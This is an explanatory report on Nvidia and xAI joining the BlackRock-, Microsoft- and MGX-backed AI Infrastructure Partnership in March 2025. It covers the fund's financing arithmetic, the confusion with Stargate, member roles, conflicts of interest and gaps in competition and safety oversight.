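# Nvidia and xAI Join the AI Infrastructure Partnership, March 2025

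## What did Nvidia and xAI join, and what was announced?

The AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) is an investment fund for AI data centres and their power supply. On 19 March 2025 its four founders, BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), Microsoft and MGX, announced that the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would join it. Until that day they had called the fund the Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership (GAIIP). In the press release, BlackRock (2025) also named two energy companies that had agreed to work with the fund, and repeated its target of $30 billion from investors, which borrowing could increase to $100 billion.

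### The founders

BlackRock (2024) had announced the fund six months earlier, on 17 September 2024, with the three other founders, one of which it was about to acquire.

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, invests other people's savings, including those of pension funds and insurers. GIP is an infrastructure investor. It operates assets including data centres, wind farms and airports, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, xAI join $30B AI investment consortium backed by Microsoft* (2025). It managed about $115 billion when the fund began, according to Mingtiandi's *BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft, MGX Ink AI Infrastructure Partnership*, and BlackRock had already agreed to buy it for $12.5 billion. That purchase closed on 1 October 2024, about two weeks after the fund began, so two of the four founders have been one company since then. BlackRock runs the fund through GIP.

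MGX is a technology investment company that Abu Dhabi created in 2024 to put money into AI infrastructure, semiconductors and products that use AI. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Microsoft was to supply "funding as well as expertise". It is also the only founder that is a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies that rent or build data centres at the greatest scale, and so the only one with an obvious use for the buildings. (It is the biggest backer of OpenAI too, which made xAI, an OpenAI rival, a surprising recruit.)

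### Why AI data centres need outside money

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued for the founders at the launch that the spending needed for AI infrastructure and its energy "goes beyond what any single company or government can finance". He was helping to raise money at the time, so he was not a neutral source, but later figures mostly support his claim.

Big technology companies used to pay for their buildings and machines with cash from their businesses, but AI has strained that practice. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) reports that the cash Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have left after capital spending has recently been smaller than the capital spending itself. The paper is by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Part of the strain comes from the computers and other equipment in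 data centres, which by a common rule of thumb account for three quarters of the cost, with the building making up the rest. The companies borrow to cover the spending because selling new shares would dilute existing shareholders and depend on a volatile stock market.

Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Bank of England expects their AI-related bonds to pass $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Smith's remark in September 2024 was closer to a forecast than a description, because most of that borrowing had not yet happened.

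When a technology company issues bonds, the debt stays on its own books. The other route is to borrow through a separate vehicle. According to BIS, a group of sponsors usually puts in equity, and the vehicle borrows the rest, often from private credit funds (lenders that are not banks), to buy or build data centres. A hyperscaler, which often holds a minority stake in the vehicle, then signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing capacity, and its payments service the debt. The hyperscaler gets its data centre without paying for it up front, and most of the borrowing stays off its balance sheet.

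AIP also combines sponsors' equity with debt to own data centres. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 release identifies a tenant, so it was unclear in March 2025 how closely AIP would follow the usual pattern.

### The fund's arithmetic

The founders wanted $30 billion of equity, which they thought could support up to $100 billion of investment. The remaining $70 billion or so would be debt, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI join $30bn AI data center fund*. Equity is the owners' money, which takes losses first and earns whatever is left after lenders receive their interest. Debt is borrowed money, which the owners must repay in full however the investment turns out.

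Borrowing magnifies the owners' gains and losses. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and its owners pay for it in AIP's proportions, with $300 million of equity and $700 million of debt. If its value fell by 10%, to $900 million, the owners would still owe $700 million, so their equity would shrink by a third, to $200 million. A 30% fall would wipe it out. A 10% rise would increase their equity by a third, which is the attraction of borrowing.

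Borrowing magnifies income in the same way. Suppose the lenders charge 6% a year, or $42 million. If the data centre brings in $80 million after running costs, the owners keep $38 million, a return of almost 13% on their $300 million. If they had paid the whole $1 billion themselves, they would have earned 8%. If the rent is lower than expected and the data centre brings in only $50 million, they keep $8 million, a return of less than 3%. Below $42 million, they cannot cover the interest. Lenders to such projects therefore care a great deal about who the tenant is and how long the lease runs.

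Some accounts have misstated these numbers. SiliconANGLE wrote that AIP hoped to raise as much as $100 billion "from companies and other backers", as if all of it would be investors' money. Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, overstated the debt in a July 2025 television interview, which appears in BlackRock's *Larry Fink Joins Leaders at the Energy and Innovation Summit in PA* (2025). He described raising $30 billion of equity and then "probably another $100 billion of debt". That would total $130 billion, 77% of it debt. A 10% fall in value would then reduce the owners' stake by 43% instead of a third. Fink was speaking off the cuff, and the written announcements all give the total as $100 billion.

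Both figures were also targets. Fink was still "in the midst of" raising the equity that July. AIP held its initial closing, when a fund formally takes in its first investors, only in October 2025, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advised one of those investors. When Nvidia and xAI joined, the fund had not yet announced any investments, Data Center Dynamics reported.

### The March release, point by point

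Much of the March announcement repeated the one from September, including the money targets. BlackRock wrote "$30 billion in capital" where the earlier text had "$30 billion of private equity capital over time", but the difference seems unimportant because BlackRock (2025) again described the $30 billion as equity when Kuwait's sovereign fund joined in June 2025.

Nvidia had advised the fund since its launch and would continue as technical adviser, according to the release. xAI was new to the fund. BlackRock called both companies global leaders in AI technology but assigned no task to xAI. The release quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the head of each energy company, but not Musk or anyone else at xAI.

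The most concrete addition was two energy companies, GE Vernova and NextEra Energy. In September the founders had promised only to "actively engage with industry leaders" on energy and supply chains. GE Vernova, which split off from General Electric in 2024, makes equipment for generating electricity. NextEra is the largest electric utility in the United States and the world's biggest producer of wind power. Both would help AIP find power for its data centres, and GE Vernova would also advise on supply chains.

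GE Vernova and NextEra "agreed to collaborate" with the partnership, according to the release, but did not become members. *Nvidia, Musk's xAI to join Microsoft, BlackRock and MGX*, a Reuters report by Sriram (2025), describes them as becoming "part of the group". The two companies had already announced a plan in January 2025 to develop gas-fired power stations. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, told investors that they would own the plants jointly and sell the power under long-term contracts. Utility Dive presumed that the buyers would be large users such as data centres. The March release adds no power station, quantity of electricity or date to that plan.

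A data-centre fund would want such partners because a finished building with no grid connection earns no rent. In the July interview, Fink said a single AI data centre could need as much as one gigawatt, which the interviewer, Brian Sullivan of CNBC, compared to the demand of about 750,000 average homes.

The founders also changed how they described energy. In September 2024 they promoted their skill in "decarbonization", and both MGX and Microsoft spoke of sustainability. Neither word appeared in the March 2025 announcement. Ketchum talked about using renewables and batteries first, and gas and nuclear later. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, described an "all-of-the-above approach" that would also reduce emissions. There were no projects to show whether the fund's plans had changed or only its wording.

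The partnership slightly widened where it planned to invest. The first plan was to invest "chiefly in the United States", with the rest in "U.S. partner countries". The second kept both and added the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies. Neither text defines a partner country, which matters for a place like the United Arab Emirates, MGX's home, because it is not in the OECD and could qualify only as a partner.

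The 2025 announcement is less explicit than the 2024 one about who can use what the fund builds. In 2024 BlackRock promised an "open architecture" with "full access on a non-exclusive basis" for many kinds of "partners and companies". The 2025 text keeps "open-architecture" and "non-exclusive", but it says the platform "supports a diverse range of partners" and no longer mentions "full access" or companies that aren't partners. This could be simple editing, and nobody involved has said otherwise. Still, the earlier wording was the closest thing to a public promise that outsiders could use the data centres on the same terms as members, and it was missing from the announcement that added xAI, a developer of frontier models (those at or near the most capable level).

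### The new name

The founders gave no reason for dropping "Global" and "Investment" from the name, and none appears in the reports by Reuters, Bloomberg, Data Center Dynamics or SiliconANGLE. The loss of "Global" probably did not signal a turn towards the United States, since the fund had put the United States first from the beginning and the release announcing the new name lengthened the list of other places where it might invest. A shorter name may just have been easier to use. BlackRock (2026) was still using it in August 2026, when it announced an agreement between AIP and North America's building trades unions.

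### The $100 billion that belonged to Stargate

The $100 billion mentioned in the March 2025 news was for Stargate, another AI infrastructure project, but some readers thought AIP had it ready to spend. The likely source of the confusion is the Reuters report. Sriram mentioned Stargate, then wrote in a new paragraph, "Investors have committed $100 billion for immediate deployment". The next paragraph is about "the consortium", meaning AIP.

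The $100 billion belonged to Stargate, a company set up to build data centres in the United States for one customer, OpenAI. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with OpenAI from 21 January, describes a plan to invest $500 billion over four years and to "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, took charge of the finances, and OpenAI took charge of operations. The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle, and MGX.

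MGX was an equity funder of Stargate and a founder of AIP. Microsoft and Nvidia, both part of AIP, are also listed as Stargate technology partners. The two projects are easy to confuse because they share these companies and both announcements included the figure of $100 billion. For AIP, that figure was an upper limit the fund might eventually reach, mostly with borrowed money.

### What the founders left out

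It is unknown how much money AIP had in March 2025. The founders wrote of "significant capital and partner interest" but, as Sriram pointed out, did not disclose the total raised. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI startup joins Microsoft-BlackRock US$30 billion AI fund* (2025) noted that the statement "didn't detail member commitments", and Data Center Dynamics found no terms for any investment by Nvidia or xAI. It is therefore unclear how much either company pledged, if anything.

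Investors in a fund often leave the choice of assets to its manager, here GIP, but large ones can negotiate a committee seat or a veto. The founders did not say whether any member had voting rights of this kind, or whether anyone would have to follow Nvidia's advice on data-centre design.

The release also gives no information on whether xAI could reserve space in AIP's data centres, or at what price. This matters because a company that trains AI models might join a fund like this mainly to secure computing power. The "non-exclusive" principle does not settle the question, since a fund can be open to every customer and still give its members priority.

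Such reticence is common in the field. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". AIP's reticence has left even the basic status of its new members unclear. In June 2025 BlackRock described Nvidia and xAI as "technology partners" and Kuwait as the first "financial anchor investor" from outside the founding group, meaning an investor whose large early commitment helps to attract others. Half a year later Ropes & Gray listed Nvidia among the founders and xAI among those giving "additional backing".

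## What does each new member contribute?

A company can help a data-centre fund by providing money, sharing knowledge of how to build, or renting the finished space. Of these contributions, AIP has documented only Nvidia's knowledge. Any other contribution from Nvidia or xAI is inferred, though some of these inferences are fairly well supported.

### Nvidia's advice

Nvidia was helping the fund before it joined. At the launch in September 2024, BlackRock wrote that Nvidia would "support" the fund with its expertise, but did not count Nvidia among the founders. Jensen Huang promised to help the fund and its portfolio companies (the businesses it would buy) with the "design and integration of AI factories".

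"AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. Advice on one is mostly about fitting the building to the computers, starting with power density, the amount of electricity each rack of computers draws. A hall with 10 megawatts can power 1,000 racks that draw 10 kilowatts each, but only 100 racks that draw 100 kilowatts each. The 100 racks take up far less floor, but each gives off ten times as much heat, and fans struggle to push enough air through them. Water carries away more than 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature, so very dense racks need liquid cooling. Pipes and heavy power cables are expensive to add to a finished building, so a fund would want this advice early.

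Designers pack chips closely, despite the heat, to keep the connections between them short. Thousands of chips work together to train a large model, and they constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. A reference design is a template for the chips, network, power and cooling that customers can copy instead of working out these tradeoffs themselves.

Madison Huang's *NVIDIA Partners With AI Infrastructure Ecosystem to Unveil Reference Design* describes a reference design that Nvidia was developing for sites that need around a gigawatt of power. Engineers start with a "digital twin", a software model of the whole site that includes the computers, the cooling and any local power generation. They can test and change the layout before anyone has chosen a location, and operators can keep using the model once the site is running. Nvidia favors designing the building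 and the computers together because, it says, separate teams tend to waste power and cooling. Jacobs, an engineering firm, coordinates the work. GE Vernova, which also works with AIP, helps with the power supply all the way to the rack.

Nobody has disclosed what Nvidia told AIP, so this design only illustrates the kind of advice it could give. AIP may not have needed much help with cooling. Aligned Data Centers, which it agreed to buy in October 2025, already had its own patented air and liquid systems, according to Aligned's *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025).

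Nvidia could also rent data centres from AIP. In its report for the quarter ending July 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed $25 billion of commitments on data-centre leases that had not yet begun, mainly for engineering and testing its own products. It did not name the landlords, and there is no evidence that AIP is one of them.

### xAI's unstated role

In the March 2025 release, BlackRock gave xAI no task, quoted neither Musk nor any xAI executive, and listed no press contact at xAI or Nvidia.

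xAI would most naturally be a tenant. It trains the Grok models, and in December 2024 it was about to double its Colossus supercomputer to 200,000 Nvidia chips, according to xAI (2024). A customer growing that fast could fill a lot of space. But xAI had built Colossus for itself, and lenders might not have welcomed it as a tenant. Developers of AI models want a great deal of computing but lack the credit to secure long contracts, Nvidia wrote in 2026. If that was true of xAI in 2025, a lease from xAI would have supported less borrowing than a lease from Microsoft.

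xAI also had experience of building quickly. By its own account Colossus was fully working after 122 days, when such projects usually take years. It followed an Nvidia reference design, though, so AIP could already get that part of the recipe from its adviser. xAI's own knowledge would be of things a template can't supply, such as having the site, the power and the construction crews ready at the same time.

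Another possibility is that xAI's name helped AIP raise money. Investors might have been reassured that a well-known AI developer wanted to be involved, especially one that competes with Microsoft-backed OpenAI. The timing fits, since the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA), Kuwait's sovereign fund, joined less than three months after xAI, and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, followed within days. *Temasek joins Microsoft, BlackRock and MGX to develop AI infrastructure* (Ngui, 2025) reports that Temasek's name appeared in BlackRock's slides for an investor day on 12 June. But when KIA joined, its managing director spoke only of AI infrastructure in general as a "driver of future growth", and large state funds take months to decide on such investments, so both funds may well have been in talks before xAI joined.

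xAI is less likely to have brought much money of its own, because it was raising money from some of the same companies. MGX and BlackRock, two of AIP's founders, and Nvidia, its technical adviser, all took part in the $6 billion funding round that xAI announced in December 2024, so they were already xAI shareholders when it joined three months later. Warfield (2025), in *Nvidia and xAI join BlackRock’s $30 billion AI infrastructure fund*, pointed out MGX's stake on the day xAI's membership was announced. In July 2025 xAI raised another $10 billion, half of it debt, according to Sacra. A company borrowing that much for its own needs seems unlikely to finance other companies' data centres.

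MGX's stake in xAI may explain xAI's membership better than any service xAI could perform. MGX had a reason to want xAI to find computing power because it was a shareholder, and it could propose new members as a founder of AIP. Nobody involved has confirmed this explanation, and xAI did not disclose how much MGX had invested.

MGX invested more in xAI in January 2026, in a $20 billion round that also included Nvidia and Cisco, a maker of networking equipment. Nvidia had planned to contribute as much as $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). On 2 February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, agreed to buy xAI for $250 billion, S&P Global (2026) reported. xAI's investors received SpaceX shares at prices that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Sacra. Unless MGX sold first, its stake in xAI is now a smaller percentage stake in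 SpaceX. An investor with 1% of xAI, for example, would have ended up with about 0.2% of the combined company.

### A changing list of members

The descriptions of AIP's members have changed with almost every announcement. Cisco (2025) published one of these announcements when it joined as a technology partner, and Aligned Data Centers (2026) published another when AIP, MGX and GIP completed their purchase of the company.

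| Date and publisher | Nvidia | xAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, BlackRock | Supporter, not a founder | Not named | BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft and MGX are the founders |
| March 2025, BlackRock | Joins, and stays on as technical adviser | Joins | GE Vernova and NextEra agree to collaborate |
| May 2025, Cisco | One of six companies leading AIP | One of six companies leading AIP | Cisco is a technology partner |
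| June 2025, BlackRock | Technology partner | Technology partner | KIA is the first financial anchor from outside the founding group |
| October 2025, Aligned Data Centers | Founder | An "addition" | KIA and Temasek are financial anchors |
| July 2026, Aligned Data Centers | Not named | Not named | Microsoft, KIA, Temasek and Cisco are not named either |

The strangest entry is the October 2025 announcement, which says Nvidia helped to establish AIP in September 2024. This contradicts what BlackRock wrote at the time and again in June 2025. Perhaps Nvidia had invested by October 2025, when AIP held its initial closing. In June, BlackRock had called KIA the "first non-founder financial anchor investor", which implies that at least some of the founders were anchor investors too. Or a press office may have used "founded" loosely.

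Ropes & Gray, Temasek's law firm, also listed Nvidia as a founder in January 2026, but this is weak confirmation because the firm probably took its list of founders from the October announcement. Its description of AIP's purpose matches a sentence in that announcement word for word. The firm also used the phrase "additional backing" for both KIA, a known investor, and xAI. This is the closest thing to a public statement that xAI put in money, but the firm had no need to describe xAI's part precisely.

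"Technology partner" is even vaguer, and the label may carry no obligation to invest, advise or rent anything. Cisco's announcement includes a standard legal disclaimer that calling another company a "partner" doesn't mean the two are in a partnership.

The October announcement from Aligned Data Centers names Larry Fink as AIP's chairman and Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, the chief executive of MGX, as its vice chairman. It mentions no post for anyone from Nvidia or xAI.

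The July 2026 announcement doesn't name Nvidia or xAI, referring only to "global technology leaders". Their absence is not evidence that they had left, because the announcement also omits Microsoft, a founder, and both anchor investors.

### Looking for the money

Nvidia's advisory role did not change when it joined, so membership presumably added either money or just a title. Nvidia could have afforded a large commitment, since its profit of $72.9 billion in the year to January 2025 was more than twice what AIP hoped to raise in equity. But the parts of its filings about investments contain no stated commitment to AIP.

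Nvidia wrote in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, that it had invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, mostly to support start-ups. It did not name the funds. By 26 July 2026 it also had $3.3 billion in what it calls "infrastructure financiers", which it did not name either.

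AIP would fit that description. The $3.3 billion is holdings that Nvidia records under the equity method, which generally applies when an investor has significant influence over a business but doesn't control it. The same line of Nvidia's balance sheet seems to have contained no such holdings in January, so they probably date from the first half of 2026. AIP and its partners completed the Aligned purchase on 21 July, five days before Nvidia's quarter ended, and funds usually collect money from their investors shortly before a purchase. The timing would fit a payment to AIP or to many other financiers equally well. Even if AIP had received the whole $3.3 billion, that would be only 11% of its $30 billion target, and Nvidia wrote of more than one financier.

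The lack of any mention of AIP doesn't rule out a commitment of $1 billion or $2 billion from Nvidia. That would be small for a company that earned $59.7 billion in a single quarter, and Nvidia could easily have included it in a larger total. Nvidia does name its partners when the sums are enormous, as with SB Energy, a developer whose leases to OpenAI it has agreed to guarantee for up to $105 billion.

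The search is less conclusive for xAI. xAI was private when it joined AIP, so it did not have to publish its accounts. In May 2026, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed its filing to go public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Web searches turn up no mention of AIP in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of that filing, but search engines often miss passages in documents that long. SpaceX might also have considered a commitment by xAI too small to mention.

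## What follows from having a chip supplier and an AI developer inside the fund?

An ordinary investor in a data centre wants rent, but Nvidia also sells the chips that go inside, and xAI competes with some of the companies that might rent the space. Each could therefore gain from AIP in ways that the other investors don't share, possibly at their expense. There is no evidence that either has done so, but AIP has published no rules that would stop them.

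### Nvidia as adviser and supplier

Nvidia can gain from AIP even if its advice is unbiased. Chips need a building, power and cooling, so every data centre AIP adds is another place to install them, and Nvidia is the leading supplier.

Nvidia's conflict of interest comes from its role in data center design. Nvidia knows well before anyone else how much power its next racks will draw, how they will connect and what cooling they will need, and it can advise AIP to build for them. A tenant with Nvidia racks can then move straight in, while one who prefers another company's chips may first have to change the pipes, power feeds or floor layout, and will count that cost against those chips. This could happen without bad faith, since Nvidia's engineers know their own products best. In BlackRock's March 2025 release, Jensen Huang described "AI factories built on NVIDIA's full-stack AI infrastructure",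 where "full-stack" means that one supplier provides the chips, the network and the software.

Suppose AIP buys a building that a tenant plans to fill with computers. Nvidia's computers would cost $500 million, and a rival's would provide the same computing power for $470 million. In a building that suited both equally, the tenant would choose the rival and save $30 million. But this building fits Nvidia's racks, and adapting it to the rival's would cost $40 million. That would bring the rival's total to $510 million, so the tenant would buy from Nvidia even though its computers cost more.

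Owning part of the building would hardly restrain Nvidia. With AIP's mix of equity and debt, the owners would put in $75 million. If Nvidia held a tenth of that, it would have $7.5 million at stake as an owner. If it kept half the price of the computers as profit, it would make $250 million as a supplier, so it could lose its whole stake and still come out far ahead.

However, the result depends on the changes costing $40 million. If they cost less than $30 million, the rival still wins. Much of an AI data centre would suit any maker's chips, because dense racks from other suppliers also need heavy power cables and liquid cooling.

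Data center tenants also usually buy their own chips, so Nvidia's influence over the sale is indirect. A large tenant will often settle the design before construction starts, and its engineers can reject any design that ties them to one supplier. Microsoft has designed its own AI chips and would have reason to object to such a design from inside the fund. GIP, which runs the fund, would too, because a building that suits only one make of chip attracts fewer bidders. At Aligned Data Centers, which AIP and its partners bought in July 2026, the existing managers still run the company independently, from Dallas, according to the news site BTW Media. Aligned's engineers presumably make most of the design decisions.

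Nvidia's pace of development is another reason to keep buildings flexible. According to Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree*, in the week Nvidia joined AIP it announced its Rubin chips and promised they would be twice as fast as Blackwell, the current generation, which was only beginning to reach most companies' data centres. Buildings last for decades. If AIP fitted one too tightly to Blackwell, it might have to refit the building for Rubin, even if every tenant bought from Nvidia.

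AIP's promise of an "open architecture" may not mean that it will accept any maker's equipment. The phrase appears in both the 2024 and 2025 releases alongside references to partners and a "broad ecosystem", but neither release mentions chips from other suppliers. AIP has published no technical standard that a rival could hold it to. Still, Nvidia probably gains much more from the number of data centers than from keeping competitors out of them.

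### Money that comes back as sales

In circular financing, a supplier funds its customers, directly or through others, and the money returns to it as sales. This could happen with AIP if Nvidia put money into the fund, the fund built a data centre, and a tenant rented it and filled it with Nvidia's chips.

This circle is indirect, because Nvidia's money would pay for the building and the tenant would have to fund the chips from another source. In the example above, none of the $500 million comes from AIP. The circle would be more direct if AIP also bought the chips and rented out the finished computers. Nvidia's December 2024 investment in xAI is a clearer case, because xAI was buying Nvidia's chips by the hundred thousand and some of the money could return to Nvidia as revenue within months.

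A supplier that funds its customers can make demand look stronger than it is. It also takes a bigger risk, because if those customers get into trouble, it loses future sales and the value of its investments at the same time. The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* that circular and opaque financing makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. AIP is better described as opaque than circular, since outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia has invested in it.

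The danger is greatest if the industry has built too much. In March 2025 Axios described companies spending heavily to support "an AI-driven world that doesn't yet exist", and gave AIP as one of its examples. It expected technology's usual cycle of overbuilding, glut, shortage and more overbuilding, as happened with memory chips around 1990 and internet connections in the dotcom years. Its best evidence was a report by The Information that Google, Meta and OpenAI were desperate for Blackwell chips but that others seemed less interested.

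Past cycles are good evidence that gluts happen, but they are little help in predicting when. A data-centre owner also has some protection that a chipmaker lacks, because a tenant with a 15-year lease must keep paying for space it doesn't need, as long as it stays solvent.

### xAI as a member and possible tenant

A frontier developer needs sites with plenty of power, and soon. AIP will know long before the public which sites it plans to buy and when they should get electricity. A member that learned this early could plan its next supercomputer around those sites.

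AIP has agreed to give this kind of notice to an outside group, North America's building trades unions. BlackRock wrote that under the August 2026 agreement, AIP will use its "anticipated project pipeline" to help the unions plan for future workforce needs. AIP could likewise tell xAI where there will be space for chips, but nobody has said that it does.

Priority as a tenant would be worth more to xAI than early notice. When data centres are scarce, even a developer with plenty of cash may wait a year or more for one, so priority can matter more than a discount. A fund can give a member priority through a right of first refusal, which lets the member match any outside offer before the landlord accepts it.

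A member might also learn what its competitors are planning. A company that asks for data center space has to disclose how much power it wants, where and from what date. If xAI learned, say, that Anthropic wanted 200 megawatts in Texas from next June, xAI could estimate how many chips Anthropic would have there and how soon Anthropic could train a larger model.

All of this is speculative. No announcement describes xAI as a tenant or as a member of an AIP committee, and in early 2025 xAI seemed to prefer building for itself. It hoped to expand its Colossus supercomputer tenfold, to a million chips, according to Semafor's *xAI, Nvidia join Microsoft-BlackRock AI fund* (2025). GIP also has a commercial reason to keep its tenants' plans confidential, because leaking them would make it harder to attract new tenants.

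Microsoft is better placed than xAI to take advantage of its membership because it is a founder, trains its own models and needs far more data-centre space. Concerns about what xAI might learn or reserve therefore apply at least as much to Microsoft. Each company has a reason to complain if AIP favours the other, but little reason to complain if AIP favours its members over outsiders such as Anthropic.

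### What "non-exclusive" would have to mean

AIP has not made its governing documents public, so outsiders cannot know what rights its members have. AIP has publicly promised to be "non-exclusive", which could mean several things. Members may be free to join other ventures, as MGX did with Stargate, the project to build data centres for OpenAI. AIP may be free to admit new members, as it did with the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek. Or outsiders may be able to rent AIP's data centres on the same terms as members.

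The fund would protect xAI's competitors only if it offered outsiders equal terms. There is little evidence that it does, since BlackRock did not repeat its 2024 offer of "full access" when xAI joined.

To treat outsiders and members equally, AIP would have to tell both about new space at the same time and quote both the same price for the same lease. It could not give members a right of first refusal. It would have to keep applicants' plans away from members' staff, including anyone who sits on AIP's committees. An independent auditor would need to check all this, because outsiders can't complain about being left out of an offer if they don't know it was made.

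American electricity regulation has similar rules. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered utilities that owned transmission lines to carry competitors' power on the same terms as their own, post their spare capacity online, and separate the employees who ran the lines from those who sold power. The case for such rules is weaker for AIP, because a transmission line is often the only route to a customer, while AIP is one landlord among many. A developer that AIP turned away could go elsewhere if it could find another site with enough power.

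Equal treatment would also prevent AIP from offering priority, one of the few things it can give a technology company that a bank can't. Without priority, some members might see little point in joining.

### OpenAI's backers and xAI

By joining AIP, xAI went into business with companies that had close ties to its main rival, OpenAI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company, and a BlackRock executive sat on OpenAI's board, as BNN Bloomberg pointed out. The executive was Bayo Ogunlesi, the head of GIP, which runs AIP. OpenAI had announced his appointment in January 2025.

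When xAI joined the fund, it was suing Microsoft, one of AIP's founders. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit company, and in November 2024 he had amended his complaint to add xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant.

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, thought the news was "sure to sting OpenAI". He wrote that OpenAI had turned to other suppliers when Microsoft couldn't get it enough Nvidia chips, and that Microsoft resented the disloyalty. "This is all about chips," he wrote. He also pointed out that AIP had chosen xAI as its only developer of frontier models, rather than OpenAI or Anthropic.

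Albergotti was right that Microsoft and OpenAI were drifting apart. Bloomberg had reported that month that Microsoft had built models it believed could compete with OpenAI's. But energy, which Albergotti also called the biggest bottleneck for Musk, seems a better reason than chips for xAI to join AIP, which planned to invest in buildings and power. Chips are a strange explanation because Nvidia decides who gets its chips, and it already supplied xAI and owned shares in it.

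He went further and wrote that Nvidia was "clearly on Musk's side". Nvidia had helped xAI to build Colossus, and Huang had boasted about it on stage the day before the AIP announcement. Yet Nvidia was also taking part in Stargate, as SiliconANGLE noted. Most of AIP's main backers had ties to both developers in March 2025:

| Company | Tie to OpenAI | Tie to xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Investor; technology partner in Stargate | Fellow member of AIP; defendant in its lawsuit |
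| BlackRock | Executive on the board | Investor |
| MGX | Equity funder of Stargate | Investor |
| Nvidia | Technology partner in Stargate | Investor and chip supplier |

Nvidia had no reason to choose between xAI and OpenAI, both very large customers, and it has since agreed to guarantee leases to OpenAI, so these companies don't divide into a Musk camp and an OpenAI camp. Nvidia and xAI joining AIP can't have hurt OpenAI badly, since Stargate's planned $500 billion was five times the most that AIP hoped to invest.

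The overlaps make confidentiality harder. MGX might be able to see the plans of both Stargate and AIP, and Ogunlesi owed duties to OpenAI while his company ran a fund that xAI had joined. Directors usually handle such conflicts by leaving the room when the subject comes up. It is not known whether AIP or OpenAI required Ogunlesi to do this.

### Did the announcement matter?

Two industry analysts gave Network World opposite answers, which appear in GIXtools' repost of its article, *Nvidia, xAI and two energy giants join genAI infrastructure initiative*. Alvin Nguyen of the research firm Forrester said, "I think it changes nothing." He complained that "this has all been done by PR", which made it hard to tell what was real. But he expected the new members to help with fundraising, because Musk "does not make small quiet moves" and Nvidia is "the face of AI".

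Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group thought the scale of the capital mattered most. "When deep pockets like Blackrock get involved at scale, it matters," he said. He acknowledged that the release gave no dollar amounts for the new commitments, but inferred from the companies involved that the project would be "massive".

The evidence available at the time better supported Nguyen's caution. BlackRock managed $11.6 trillion, but nearly all of that belonged to its clients, who would each have to decide whether to invest in AIP. The figure indicates how many investors BlackRock could approach, but it is a poor guide to how much they would commit.

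Bickley had his own doubts about what the money would achieve. He compared AI infrastructure with 5G mobile networks, which had cost more than $700 billion and, in his view, had fallen short of expectations. He also predicted that projects on this scale would eventually turn AI computing power into a commodity. That would help the businesses that buy it but hurt Nvidia, since sellers of a commodity have to compete on price.

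### Competition and safety oversight

No competition authority appears to have ruled on AIP's membership. Brazil approved the purchase of Aligned in January 2026, according to BNamericas' *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (2026). Aligned is based in Texas, but the sale included ODATA, which runs data centres in Brazil, as TeleSíntese's *Consórcio conclui compra da Aligned Data Centers por US$ 40 bilhões* (2026) explains. Merger reviews mainly concern the effects of a change in ownership, so Brazil's approval doesn't settle what Nvidia or xAI may do inside the fund. A deal of this size would normally need to pass an American review too, but American reviews are confidential unless the authorities object. It is unclear whether any legislator has taken an interest in AIP.

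Competition authorities sometimes examine ties that fall short of a takeover. In 2024 CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case on a contract under which Microsoft invested in the French AI developer Mistral, supplied it with supercomputing and offered its models to cloud customers. An authority might ask similar questions about AIP, whose members include a chip supplier and two companies that compete in AI models. It would first have to find out what the members had agreed, which is secret.

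The March 2025 announcement attached no safety conditions to the computing capacity that AIP would finance. It didn't specify who could rent the data centres, what tests the tenants' models had to pass or how well the owners had to protect the buildings against theft and sabotage. The closest it came to mentioning safety was a remark by MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, about AI's "responsible and inclusive development". Such omissions are normal for an infrastructure fund, which writes its announcements for investors.

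In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues argued that companies that rent out computing power could do more to help governments oversee AI, because the most capable models need so much computing power. These companies could secure their systems, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing and enforce the rules by cutting off anyone who breaks them.

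AIP could do only part of this as a landlord. It would know who rents each building and how much electricity they use, which is enough to identify a very large user of computing. It would not know whether that user was training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The company that operates the computers could find out much more easily. AIP could, however, write leases that require tenants to take certain security measures or follow a published safety policy, and it could evict those who didn't.

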